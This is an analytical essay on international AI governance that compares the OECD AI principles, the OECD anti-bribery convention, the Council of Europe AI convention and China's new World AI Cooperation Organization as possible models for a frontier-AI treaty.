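Most of the evidence comes from the governments themselves. The OECD reported in 2024 that 41 of the 46 adherent countries had a national AI strategy and three more were preparing one, whereas only a few countries had one in 2017. Italy, Lithuania, South Korea and Türkiye told the OECD that they had drawn on the principles in their strategies. Denmark and Ireland put them into public-sector guidelines, and Mexico used them in its advice on personal data.

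This shows that officials read the principles and found them useful, but not that their governments would have acted differently without them. Interest in AI was growing everywhere, and China published a national plan in 2017, two years before the principles existed. By January 2024 the 46 adherent countries and the European Union had reported 850 initiatives to the OECD's database of AI policies, about 18 each, while the other 23 jurisdictions had reported 170, about 7 each. This comparison is rough because adherents are mostly richer and more used to answering OECD surveys, and because the count includes scholarships and research grants that governments might have funded anyway.

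The OECD also sent a questionnaire to the adherents' delegates. Most respondents described the effects of adhering as positive, and a few were neutral. Only 17 answered a question about the opportunities of generative AI, and only seven answered the one about its risks. The respondents' main complaint was that the principles were too broad to turn into practical measures. Several thought that governments would also need regulation, and one wanted more work on whether the principles were effective against the risks of frontier systems. Some asked the OECD to set up better ways of monitoring progress, which suggests they thought the existing reports did little to hold governments to the principles.

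### Why the principles are a poor test of a host

The principles were easy to accept because a government could endorse them without changing what it did. For example, the principle on safety says that AI systems should not pose "unreasonable safety and/or security risks", but it does not define an unreasonable risk, set a test for one or specify who decides, and no inspector checks whether companies comply. A convention on frontier models might require a government to stop its most valuable company from releasing a product. China's support for a general statement about safety in 2019 is weak evidence of how it would respond to such a requirement.

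The OECD's general principles can help prepare the way for binding rules. The European Union and the Council of Europe avoided a long argument by borrowing an OECD definition that many governments had already accepted, but they made the binding rules themselves. The OECD could help in the same way with an AI convention negotiated elsewhere, by settling terms and methods before the talks began.

The OECD's ability to host a convention is better judged by what happened when it asked governments to do something difficult, as in its 1997 treaty against bribery. Its later AI work also offers some evidence, mainly about whether it has the staff and money to run a system that governments have agreed on.

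### Running AI programmes

The Global Partnership on AI began as a Canadian and French plan for an international panel modelled on the UN-backed climate science panel. At the 2019 G7 summit in Biarritz, every member except the United States supported it. The United States joined in 2020, partly to shape the new body and partly to build a coalition that would isolate China, according to *A new institution for governing AI* (2024), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings. The United States favoured placing the partnership at the OECD and basing it on the 2019 principles. The aim of isolating China made it harder to include the country with the most frontier developers after the United States.

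The partnership started with 15 members, including India and Singapore, and had 29 by 2024, including Argentina, Brazil and Senegal. Brookings calls this growth its clearest success but describes three serious problems in how it worked:

- Centres in Montreal and Paris organised nearly all the substantive work, so other members had little control over it.
- The founders had kept contributions small or voluntary to attract members, and governments found it almost impossible to send money to a centre that belonged to another government. Staff came and went.
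- Many experts joined expecting to advise on policy, while the United States and some large European countries insisted that only governments should make it.

In July 2024 the OECD announced that it would merge the partnership with its own AI work, bringing together 44 countries, six of them from outside the organisation. The partnership gained access to the OECD's regular dues and a direct link to the committee that had written the principles. The founders of an AI convention could avoid the same difficulties if, before inviting anyone, they settled who would pay and gave later members a real share of the work. Brookings estimates that any new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. A treaty body with its own evaluators would need far more.

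The commentary concludes that the UN should bring together existing organisations instead of creating a new one. The partnership's history supports using an established host, but it is no reason to prefer the OECD to the UN's agencies, which also have permanent staff and compulsory dues.

The OECD also runs the reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima process, which has a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Since February 2025, companies have been able to answer a standard questionnaire about how they identify and manage risks, and the OECD publishes their answers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first to agree to take part. Reporting is voluntary, and the OECD does not audit the answers. A convention could make the questionnaire compulsory and give independent evaluators the right to check the answers, but the parties would have to enforce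 both through their own laws.

By the time of the Brookings commentary, the Friends of the Hiroshima Process group had 53 member countries, including Kenya, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates. As with the OECD principles, a text from a few rich countries gained wide support while requiring little of its supporters.

The OECD already works with the UN on AI. It sent comments to the Secretary-General's advisory body in March 2024 and to the organisers of the Global Dialogue in April 2026. The UN scientific panel's preliminary report, published in July 2026, cited the OECD's policy database and AI incident monitor, among other resources. The monitor collects incidents from news reports around the world, so it misses accidents that companies keep quiet. If a treaty required companies to report such accidents in confidence, OECD staff could analyse the reports even with the UN as host, provided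 that parties such as China trusted them with the information.

### The British G20 presidency in 2027

Britain may try the G20 route again. The UK government's *Growth and opportunity set to be at the heart of UK-hosted G20* announced the country's 2027 presidency with an emphasis on growth, trade and investment. Prime Minister Andy Burnham changed that emphasis at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, when he promised to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards" for safe AI development, according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* (2026). In November he proposed the Manchester Compact to fulfil that promise. He hopes leaders will agree on it at their summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026).

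An OECD committee wrote the AI principles in 2019. This time Britain has given much of the preparation to its own AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. 10 Downing Street said that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. In October the institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) explained that the aim was to help establish good practice that could later inform formal standards, not to impose requirements on developers.

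The politics are also less favourable than in 2019, when the G20 received a finished text that the United States and most of the other rich members had just adopted. The American government now opposes a global regulator and has used its G20 presidency to promote a different agenda. During that presidency, ministers meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, agreed on the AI Prosperity Objectives, which the G20 (2026) published in September. These are nine voluntary aims, almost all about skills, training and jobs, and they place no safety duty on developers. The ministers also recalled the 2019 principles, which the United States and China both still accept.

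The previous year had also produced little. Only five of the 195 commitments made at the leaders' summit in South Africa concerned AI, and the G7 Research Group (2025), which tracks such promises, judged most of them unambitious. Alex Krasodomski of the London think tank Chatham House argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) that the British presidency is a chance to secure safeguards against loss of control over AI, but only if the United States and China are on board.

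Burnham's own model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis. He told the General Assembly that small working groups had agreed on principles that each country then put into effect, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). The comparison leaves out the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009 and whose members agree to let the others review how they have carried out its standards. The AI principles never had an equivalent. The OECD could organise such reviews for a Manchester Compact, but China and India would have to accept scrutiny from an organisation to which they do not belong. Without reviews, China, India and the United States could welcome the compact, as they welcomed the principles in 2019, and still not change what they do.

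## The OECD's anti-bribery convention: a binding treaty from a small group

The OECD's anti-bribery convention makes governments responsible for restraining their own companies, much as an AI convention might. Since 1999 its parties have had to treat the bribery of foreign officials as a crime, and they review one another's performance in public. A small group of states agreed on these duties within months. But China and India are still outside the treaty after 27 years, and the United States, which wanted it most, cut back its own enforcement in 2025.

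### Why no country wanted to act alone

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) of 1977 made it a crime for US companies to bribe foreign officials. Many people then considered such payments an ordinary cost of doing business abroad, according to *Toward an Interest Group Theory* (2019). Twenty years later the United States was still the only country with such a law, according to Transparency International's *OECD Anti-Bribery Convention at 25*. Several European governments let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxable profits.

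Suppose that companies from countries A, B and C bid for a road contract and the minister in charge expects a bribe. If only A forbids its company to pay, a company from B or C wins the contract. The minister still gets the money, so A has lost exports without reducing corruption. If all three countries forbid bribes, none of them loses business to the others because of its ban, although a company from a fourth country can still pay.

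As with bribery, if only one government restrained its AI developers, they would lose business to foreign competitors. But bribery mostly harms the country whose official takes the money, whereas a dangerous model could also harm the country that built it. A government therefore has more reason to act alone on AI than it had on bribery.

The United States first sought a treaty at the UN. A committee of the Economic and Social Council drafted an agreement on illicit payments in the late 1970s, but the General Assembly never adopted it. The OECD set up its Working Group on Bribery in 1994 and began with recommendations. In May 1997 its Council called on members to promptly make foreign bribery a crime. Negotiators adopted a treaty that November, and governments signed it in December.

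The OECD went from its first recommendation on bribery to a treaty in less than four years, but its AI principles have not led to one in more than seven. The bribery treaty came faster partly because the United States had already restricted its own companies and wanted their competitors to face the same rules. Neither the United States nor China is in that position on frontier AI. The European Union is closer to it, because its AI Act already places duties on developers of the largest models, but it has few such developers of its own and less influence over the countries that have more.

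### Strict duties and an export threshold

The OECD's *Convention on Combating Bribery of Foreign Public Officials in International Business Transactions* (1997) requires each party to make it a crime to offer, promise or give a foreign official an undue advantage to win or keep international business. It does not cover the officials who take the bribes. Parties must be able to punish companies as well as individuals, with penalties comparable to those for bribing their own officials. Article 5 bars "considerations of national economic interest" and relations with another state from influencing investigations or prosecutions. The treaty leaves the legal methods to each government but requires equivalent results.

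Under Article 15, the treaty would enter into force once five of the ten largest OECD exporters had accepted it, provided those five accounted for at least 60 per cent of the ten's combined exports. An annex fixed each country's share in advance. The dates below come from the OECD's table of ratifications, *Convention on Combating Bribery of Foreign Public Officials in International Business Transactions* (2024).

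| Country | Date of acceptance | Share of the ten's exports | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 13 October 1998 | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| Germany | 10 November 1998 | 17.5% | 32.1% |
| United States | 8 December 1998 | 19.7% | 51.8% |
| United Kingdom | 14 December 1998 | 8.3% | 60.1% |
| Canada | 17 December 1998 | 6.3% | 66.4% |

Britain's acceptance took the total just past 60 per cent, and Canada was the fifth of the ten to accept. The treaty entered into force 60 days later, on 15 February 1999, with 12 parties. France, Italy and the Netherlands, also among the ten, did not accept it until 2000 or early 2001.

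The formula assured each large exporter that it would not have to act long before its main competitors. It also meant that no single exporter could block the treaty, because even without the United States the other nine had about 80 per cent of the exports. Computing capacity, the likely measure for an AI treaty, is more concentrated than exports were. A country with more than 40 per cent of the total could block a 60 per cent threshold alone, and the United States probably has at least that share of the capacity for training frontier models.

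The convention also had a fallback in case the threshold was not met. If the treaty was not in force by the end of 1998, any two states that had accepted it could choose to apply it between themselves, and others could join them. Nobody needed this clause, because Canada's acceptance met the threshold two weeks before that date. An AI convention could include a similar clause, which would give a large state time to join without letting it delay the treaty indefinitely.

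### Who could join, and who did

All 29 OECD members at the time and five non-members (Argentina, Brazil, Bulgaria, Chile and Slovakia) signed the treaty before it entered into force. Under Article 13, a state that did not sign can accede only if it belongs to the OECD or has become a full participant in the Working Group on Bribery. According to the OECD's *Working Group on Bribery*, the group decides by consensus whether to accept a new country, so any member can block its entry.

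The OECD's *Participation Plan* (2025) also requires a non-member that wants full participation to commit to joining the convention as soon as possible, endorse four OECD recommendations and pay a fee. Most countries first spend some years as a "participant", which lets them observe meetings and prepare their laws.

Ukraine's accession shows how long joining can take. It became a participant in the group in February 2023, according to Infokava's *Ukraine joins the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention*, and a full member in December 2025. Its parliament approved accession in March 2026 but did not bring the criminal code into line with the treaty until November. On 4 December the foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, announced that he had completed the process, according to LB.ua's *Україна приєдналася до Антикорупційної конвенції ОЕСР* (2026). The treaty binds a new party 60 days after it deposits its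 instrument of accession, so Ukraine should become the 47th party in early February 2027.

The treaty had 34 parties by the end of 2001, but it took until January 2024 to add the next 12. Twelve of the 46 parties did not sign the original text and joined by accession:

- Colombia, Costa Rica, Estonia, Israel, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia, which have since become OECD members
- Croatia, Peru and Romania, which are candidates for membership
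- Russia, which wanted to become a member when it acceded in 2012
- South Africa, which has never applied.

The OECD requires its members to join the convention, which probably explains this pattern better than the treaty's merits do. Sybiha described Ukraine's accession as a milestone on the way to membership. Thailand hopes to join the OECD by 2028 and has to accede before the Working Group can assess its application, according to The Star's *Thailand faces anti-bribery hurdle in 2028 OECD bid* (2026). In September 2026 it was still preparing three legal changes, including one to stop companies claiming tax deductions for bribes. Indonesia, another candidate for membership, and Mauritius, which is not a candidate, have also asked to accede.

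This incentive is weak for a government that does not want to join the OECD. The group has listed China and India since December 2013 as countries it may invite to individual meetings, and neither has become even a participant. Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam are in the same category. The parties, including Ukraine, account for more than two-thirds of world exports and almost 90 per cent of outgoing foreign investment, according to the OECD's *5 key data insights on how the worlds largest economies are combatting* (2026). Nearly a third of world exports therefore come from countries outside the treaty, above all China.

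Russia's experience may make a government such as China's more reluctant to join an OECD convention on AI. In April 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the OECD Council, on which Russia had no seat, suspended it from the Working Group except for the monitoring of its own compliance. Russia remained bound by the treaty but lost its part in running it. The founders of an AI convention could reduce this risk by letting the parties' own conference, rather than the Council, control participation.

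### Peer review

The treaty has no court, and nobody can fine a government that breaks it. Instead, Article 12 commits the parties to monitoring one another through the Working Group. Reviews proceed in phases:

1. Reviewers check whether a country's laws meet the treaty's standards.
2. They examine whether investigators, prosecutors and courts apply those laws in practice.
3. From 2010 a third phase concentrated on enforcement.
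4. The current phase, which began in 2016, looks at how a country detects foreign bribery, enforces its laws and holds companies liable, and at problems left over from earlier reviews.

Examiners visit the country under review and hear from companies, academics and campaign groups. The Working Group then adopts a report by "consensus minus one", which means the country cannot veto the findings. The group publishes all its reports. If a government does too little, the group can write to its ministers, criticise it in a press release, send a delegation or warn investors to take extra care in that country.

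Britain tested this system in 2006, when its Serious Fraud Office dropped an investigation into the arms company BAE Systems and its sales to Saudi Arabia. The government said the case threatened cooperation against terrorism, and the courts later accepted the decision. The Working Group criticised Britain, sent examiners back for another review and pressed it to replace its old bribery laws. It never got the investigation reopened, but Parliament passed a strict new Bribery Act in 2010. Domestic critics had also campaigned for the law, so the group's pressure was only one reason it passed.

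The group still puts pressure on rich members. At a meeting in March 2025, it agreed to send letters of concern to ministers in Norway and Spain, rejected Poland's plan for reform as insufficient and heard Denmark apologise for late reports, according to the OECD's *Public Summary Record* (2025). But governments can ignore this pressure. Spain had fully carried out only 15 of the 70 recommendations in its 2022 report and had done nothing about 34, according to National Law Review's *Spain's Wavering Commitment to Anti-Corruption Enforcement* (2025). In the OECD's *Colombia needs to urgently address serious deficiencies in its foreign bribery framework* (2025), the group expressed concern that Colombia, by then an OECD member, had increasingly disengaged from its obligations.

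Review without a veto would be worth copying in an AI convention, but it would be harder to carry out. Bribery reviewers mostly read laws, court records and statistics, while AI reviewers would also need access to companies' models and test results, which a government might refuse to share with 45 others.

### Whether the treaty reduced bribery

By the end of 2024, according to the OECD, the parties had convicted or sanctioned at least 752 individuals and 315 companies for foreign bribery in criminal proceedings and had imposed another 201 civil or administrative sanctions. Enforcement is uneven, since 16 of the 46 parties had never punished anyone for foreign bribery. New criminal sanctions against individuals fell from about 30 a year before 2022 to about 22 a year afterwards.

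These figures show that some governments prosecute, but not that companies bribe less. The best evidence on whether they do comes from a survey of foreign companies in Vietnam. A treaty against bribery also makes companies less willing to admit to it, so Jensen and Malesky, in *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements*, used a question that hid whether any particular company had paid bribes. Half the companies received a list of ordinary business practices, the other half received the same list with bribery added, and all of them reported only how many items applied to them. For example, if the first group averaged 1.5 items and the second 1.8, about 30 per cent of companies would have paid bribes.

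Jensen and Malesky compared companies from states in the treaty with companies from other states, before and after the tougher third phase of reviews began in 2010. Bribery fell sharply among companies from treaty states and rose about as sharply among the others. In a later summary, they concluded that the treaty had reduced bribery by the companies it covered but that its effect on global bribery remained an open question.

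*“Leakage” in international regulatory regimes* (Chapman, Jensen and colleagues, 2021) presents a mathematical model in which the treaty itself causes bribery to rise among other companies. When companies from member countries stop bribing, they win less business, so their competitors find the contracts more attractive and pay more to get them. Another possibility is that Vietnamese officials demanded more from companies that could still pay, to replace lost income. Bribery might also have been rising throughout Vietnam, in which case the treaty did more good than a simple before-and-after comparison suggests. Many of Vietnam's investors come from places outside the treaty, such as Taiwan and Singapore, so bribery by other companies may rise less in countries where most investors come from member countries.

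Studies of trade and investment suggest that the convention's effect on law-abiding companies varies. *The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention* (D'Souza, 2009) found that after countries put the treaty into effect, their exports to more corrupt countries fell relative to their exports to less corrupt ones. Lorenzo Crippa found that the rules deterred investment in extremely corrupt countries but could help companies in moderately corrupt ones, perhaps because a company that credibly cannot pay a bribe can more easily refuse demands for one. The cost to the founding group may therefore be lower than its companies fear.

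The Duke Center for International Development's *Did OECD Anti-Bribery Convention Increase Bribery* concludes that a treaty should include as many relevant countries as possible and strengthen enforcement from the start. Few countries are relevant to frontier AI, but China is one of them. If the same kind of leakage occurred, an OECD convention without China would shift customers and investment towards Chinese developers.

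### The American retreat in 2025

On 10 February 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in FCPA enforcement, arguing that the law barred American companies from what the White House called "practices common among international competitors". The same complaint had led the United States to seek the treaty. By 2025 most of those competitors' governments had similar laws, but many hardly enforced them, and China had not joined the treaty.

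The Department of Justice resumed enforcement in June under new guidelines. Prosecutors were to prioritise cases involving drug cartels, harm to identifiable American competitors, national security or clear personal corruption. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *2025 Year-End FCPA Update* (2026) counted 164 FCPA cases in Trump's first term and 96 under President Biden, but only eight in 2025. Another law firm, Paul, Weiss, reported that the department had dropped about half of its open investigations. The slowdown continued in 2026. *The State Of FCPA Enforcement*, by the lawyer Thad McBride, noted that by July the department's website listed only one corporate case for the year.

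The policy is hard to reconcile with Article 5, because the order's title gives American economic and national security as its purpose. The administration could reply that Article 5 also makes investigations subject to each party's own rules, and that every prosecutor must set priorities. In March 2025 the Working Group heard other parties' concerns and asked the United States to report again in June. Nicola Bonucci, who oversaw the treaty's drafting, and former chairs of the group wrote to the attorney general to protest, according to the International Bar Association's *Trump’s ‘America First’ stamp on foreign bribery enforcement*. Neither the group's request nor the letter could compel the United States to prosecute.

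The treaty has survived the pause in American enforcement. The United States remains a member and has kept its anti-bribery law, and Ukraine joined after the pause. In March 2025 Britain, France and Switzerland set up a joint taskforce of prosecutors, according to Compliance Chief 360's *Anti-Bribery and Anti-Corruption Enforcement post-FCPA Pause*. But the treaty had relied heavily on American prosecutors, who could also pursue foreign companies listed on American stock exchanges. An AI convention would depend even more on the United States, and a president could stop enforcing it without withdrawing.

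### The UN convention that followed

In December 2000 the UN General Assembly decided to negotiate a treaty against corruption. Delegates wrote it in Vienna between January 2002 and October 2003, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote. The UN Convention against Corruption entered into force in December 2005 and now has about 190 parties, including the United States, China, India and Russia.

| | OECD convention (1997) | UN convention (2003) |
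|---|---|---|
| Parties in late 2026 | 46 | About 190 |
| Who can join | OECD members, and others that the Working Group accepts | Any state |
| Subject | Paying bribes to foreign officials | Most kinds of corruption, prevention and the return of stolen assets |
| Is paying foreign officials a crime? | Parties must make it one | Parties must make it one |
| Can economic interests affect a prosecution? | No | No specific rule |
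| Who adopts a review | The whole Working Group, without the reviewed state's consent | Two other parties, with the reviewed state's consent |
| What reviewers publish | The full report | A summary, and the full report only if the reviewed state agrees |

The UN treaty is weaker on some points, but it covers far more than the OECD convention. It requires parties to make several kinds of corruption a crime, including the taking of bribes by their own officials. For other kinds, such as bribery between private companies, governments need only consider doing so. The larger difference is in the reviews. Under rules that the UN treaty's parties agreed on in 2009, two countries chosen by lot examine each party, and they visit only if it agrees. A government with a poor record can keep most of the findings private.

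The smaller treaty helped prepare the larger one. Article 16 of the UN convention defines the bribery of foreign officials in nearly the same words as Article 1 of the OECD's, and its preamble mentions the earlier treaty with appreciation. By 2002 the rich countries had already accepted the duty to criminalise such bribery and had some experience applying it, so they had no reason to resist it in Vienna and good reason to want other exporters to accept it.

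The OECD convention probably did not cause the UN treaty, though. The General Assembly had urged states to make foreign bribery a crime in 1996, a year before the OECD signing, and governments in the Americas had already written a regional treaty against corruption. Many poorer countries cared most about recovering money that former rulers had hidden abroad. The OECD treaty does not address this, but the UN convention devotes a chapter to it. An AI treaty that grew from a small group's text might similarly need a chapter on access to the technology.

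The UN convention reached countries that the OECD's convention had excluded or failed to attract. China joined the UN convention in 2006 and made bribing foreign officials a crime in 2011, but there are hardly any known prosecutions of Chinese companies for it. Strict reviewers would have asked about that in public. If other governments press China to join the OECD's convention, it can point to its membership of the UN's, so the wider treaty may have made the stricter one easier to avoid.

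## Two AI treaties signed outside the United Nations

Governments have two treaties against bribery, a strict one among a few dozen states and a looser one open to all. AI also has two treaties already, both made outside the UN. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 European states, opened a convention on AI for signature, with detailed duties and a slow procedure for admitting outsiders. In July 2026 China and 28 other countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which promises poorer countries better access to AI. Neither treaty sets firm limits on frontier models. The United States signed the European treaty and China signed the Shanghai one, but they have yet to sign the same AI treaty.

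### Who wrote the Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is separate from the European Union, although all 27 EU countries belong to it. It runs the European Court of Human Rights and has produced more than 200 treaties. Its members negotiated the AI convention with the EU and 11 non-member states: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. No African country took part, and neither did China or India.

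The talks lasted about 18 months, according to Javadi's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us*. Representatives of 68 civil society and industry groups joined the discussions, but the EU and the United States largely decided the substance. The negotiators kept non-governmental organisations out of the drafting committee at the United States' request, so the people most likely to object to exemptions were absent when governments wrote them.

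The treaty's full name is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. It requires each party to see that AI systems respect human dignity, equality and privacy, and that their use is transparent and open to oversight. The more specific duties concern what happens when a system could harm someone:

- People whose rights a system significantly affects must be able to get enough information to challenge its decisions, and must have somewhere to complain.
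- Governments must have measures for identifying, assessing and reducing risks, including testing before first use "where appropriate".
- Each government must consider whether to ban uses that it judges incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- Each party must have an independent national oversight mechanism, and must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and regularly after that.

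These duties are binding, unlike the OECD's AI principles. But the parties have left most of the detail to national law, and the treaty has no court. If two parties disagree about what it requires, they must settle the matter by negotiation or other peaceful means.

### The price of keeping the United States in

American negotiators wanted light duties for private companies. Article 3 applies the whole treaty to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each government must address the risks, either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". It announces its choice in a formal declaration, which it can change at any time.

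Two governments could both claim to honour the treaty while giving people different protection. If a company's AI screening tool unfairly rejects a job applicant in a country that applies the treaty to companies, the applicant should be able to learn how the system reached its decision and contest it. In a country that chooses other measures, the applicant may have only the existing law against discrimination.

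Javadi calls this arrangement an opt-out and reports that the United States and its non-European allies pressed for it. He thinks the Americans might otherwise have left the talks. The EU gave way even though its own AI Act covers private companies without any such choice. "Opt-out" is a little strong, because a government that takes other measures must still serve the treaty's purpose, though it seems hard to prove that those measures are too weak.

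The exemption for national security is broader. A party need not apply the treaty to AI activities that protect its national security interests, provided that it respects international law and its own democratic institutions. The treaty does not cover national defence at all. The United States wanted this, and European governments probably did too, since they also guard their control over intelligence services and the AI Act contains a similar exclusion.

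The concession on companies secured an American signature but not ratification. President Biden's administration signed on the first day. President Trump took office four months later, and his government has since rejected global governance of AI outright, so ratification looks unlikely while he is president. The weaker wording remains in the treaty for every other party. The negotiators of the mine ban treaty, by contrast, refused the exceptions the United States sought at Oslo, and it did not sign.

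The choice does limited damage to the treaty because it lowers the minimum without stopping anyone from doing more. The EU can apply the treaty's duties to companies through the AI Act whatever the United States does. Gilligan's argument that states can accept duties of different weight fits this case better than the testing of frontier models.

Javadi drew a pessimistic lesson for the UN, where he saw three possible outcomes. The AI powers might block binding rules, they might secure a weak treaty that served their own interests, or the other states might adopt a strict treaty that the powers refused to join. He considered the strict treaty more plausible and compared it with the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. He would still prefer a binding treaty with fewer parties, because its members could work to attract the rest.

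The Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted four months later, contains no binding rules on AI. This outcome is closest to the one Javadi thought unlikely, although governments never designed the Compact as a treaty. He may have overestimated support for binding rules among countries without frontier developers, many of which cared more about access.

### Who can join, and on whose terms

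The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The threshold does not depend on exports, computing capacity or population. Five small countries with no frontier AI developers could therefore bring the treaty into force, and no large state can delay it. The anti-bribery convention's formula protected exporters from having to act before their competitors, but negotiators had less need for that protection here because a country loses little business by giving its citizens a right to complain about a government algorithm.

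The United States, Britain and the EU signed the treaty when it opened for signature in Vilnius, according to Roth's *US, EU, UK, and others sign legally enforceable AI treaty*. Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway and San Marino signed the same day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. Only ratifications count towards the five needed for the treaty to enter into force, and the Council of Europe's treaty office publishes the current list of ratifications.

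The EU's acceptance would count towards the five the treaty needs, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member. But an agreement that the EU concludes also binds its 27 member states. The European Commission proposed in June 2025 that the EU accept the treaty, and *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) accompanied that proposal.

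The 11 non-members that helped to write the text can sign without anyone's permission. Under Article 31, any other non-member must wait until the treaty is in force and then be invited by the Council's Committee of Ministers, in which each member state has a seat. Before inviting a state, the Committee must consult the parties and get the consent of all of them. The Committee also votes on the invitation, and every party with a seat on it must vote in favour. The Council's earlier cybercrime treaty uses much the same method.

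If Andorra ratified the convention, it could therefore keep out India, which would have no right to reasons and no way to appeal.

The preamble to the Council of Europe (2024) treaty recognises the value of extending cooperation to "other States that share the same values". Shared values are a reasonable test for joining a treaty on human rights. A government that jails its critics is unlikely to give them an effective way to challenge a surveillance system, and its presence in the conference of the parties could make reviews less honest. But if a treaty is meant to protect against dangerous models, the same test could exclude the governments whose laboratories other countries most need to know about.

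A state that is admitted has considerable influence over later changes, because an amendment takes effect only when all the parties have accepted it. This rule answers part of the argument from consent, but it also makes the text harder to revise with each new member.

### How far the convention reaches frontier AI

The convention applies to AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A model that helped someone make a pathogen would threaten the right to life, so a government could use the convention to justify strict controls on it, but the convention would not require those controls.

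The convention's main gap is that it does not cover research and development on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing or similar work could itself interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It would probably cover a test that let a model break into a hospital's computers, but probably not the training of a dangerous model that a laboratory kept isolated, even if the model's weights were poorly protected against theft. Many proposals for frontier AI aim to catch risks at this stage, before a system is released.

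The convention also has no capability or compute threshold. The parties agree to exchange useful information about AI's effects, including risks that arise in research, but only "as appropriate", and they don't have to report incidents to any international office. Given these gaps, the national security exemption and each party's choice over how to cover private companies, little in the convention would directly bind a company such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

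Its structure is more promising. According to the preamble, further instruments may supplement the convention. The conference of the parties could discuss a protocol on frontier models, which would already have definitions, a reporting system and a group of governments used to treating AI as a subject of binding law. But if only parties to the convention could join the protocol, each of them could veto China's membership.

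### The organisation in Shanghai

Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2025, at Shanghai's annual AI conference. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, the day before the next conference. The process was faster than the Council of Europe's negotiation, but the signatories had less to disagree about.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and seeks the "healthy, orderly development" of AI for everyone's benefit. Its headquarters are in Shanghai. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities,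 lists its main functions as harmonising technical standards, making different systems work together and supporting open-source AI. The draft that Kazakhstan published before signing limited cooperation to civilian purposes, according to Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan May Become Founding Member of New International AI Organization*. Kazakhstan accepted public comments on the draft until 15 July and signed the agreement the next day, so the comments can hardly have changed the text.

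None of these functions requires a government to restrain a company. China's case for the organisation is mainly about development. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presented the organisation as an answer to poorer countries' calls to close the gap in digital technology and AI. At the conference, President Xi Jinping criticised restrictions on exports of advanced chips and said that AI should not be one country's solo enterprise, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*.

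Support for open-source AI appeals to countries that cannot afford to train their own models. It could also conflict with safety, so an organisation that helps its members share models would need a rule about which ones are too dangerous to publish. The members could set that rule in harmonised technical standards.

China is also the depositary, and ratification has begun. La Verità reported that Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said China was the first to ratify. The Russian government accepted the agreement in November and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing, according to Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026). Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but the Russian government's decree took effect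 that day, so the date may apply only to Russia.

Guo also said that China would manage the new body's work, on principles of joint consultation. For a government considering joining, the rules on voting, staff and money matter more than the aims. If each member has one vote, a majority of poorer countries could direct the organisation's spending. If China supplies most of the money and staff, it could have more influence in practice, whatever the voting rules.

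WAICO held its first summit in Beijing, where Iran proposed a department for AI ethics and called for affordable access to computing power and models. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reported that some members welcomed the idea of a department. An Iranian foreign ministry official also urged action against the military use of AI, though this seems to be outside the organisation's civilian purpose.

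### Members, absentees and the UN

The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) counted Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, 10 African countries and 12 Asian countries among the founders, which with China make 29. On that count, no EU member was a founder, and neither were the United States, Britain or Canada. KT.kz's *Kazakhstan Becomes Founding Member of Global AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) listed Egypt and Qatar as founders. Other African and Asian founders include Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa.

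Other governments could join easily. Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and several sent their ambassadors in China to sign. By November there were 38 founding members, and Guo invited more. A country that signed two weeks after the ceremony, as Iran did, could still call itself a founder. This gave governments a reason to sign early, before they had seen how the organisation would work.

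Chinese officials present the organisation as a supporter of the UN, which China says it wants to lead on AI. Klerk.ru reports that the organisation will use the UN as its central platform, and Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. But following the Charter's purposes does not make the organisation part of the UN, and the General Assembly has no authority over its budget or choice of members. China could strengthen the link by seeking a formal relationship agreement with the UN, like those the specialised agencies have.

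### Where the organisation sits among the others

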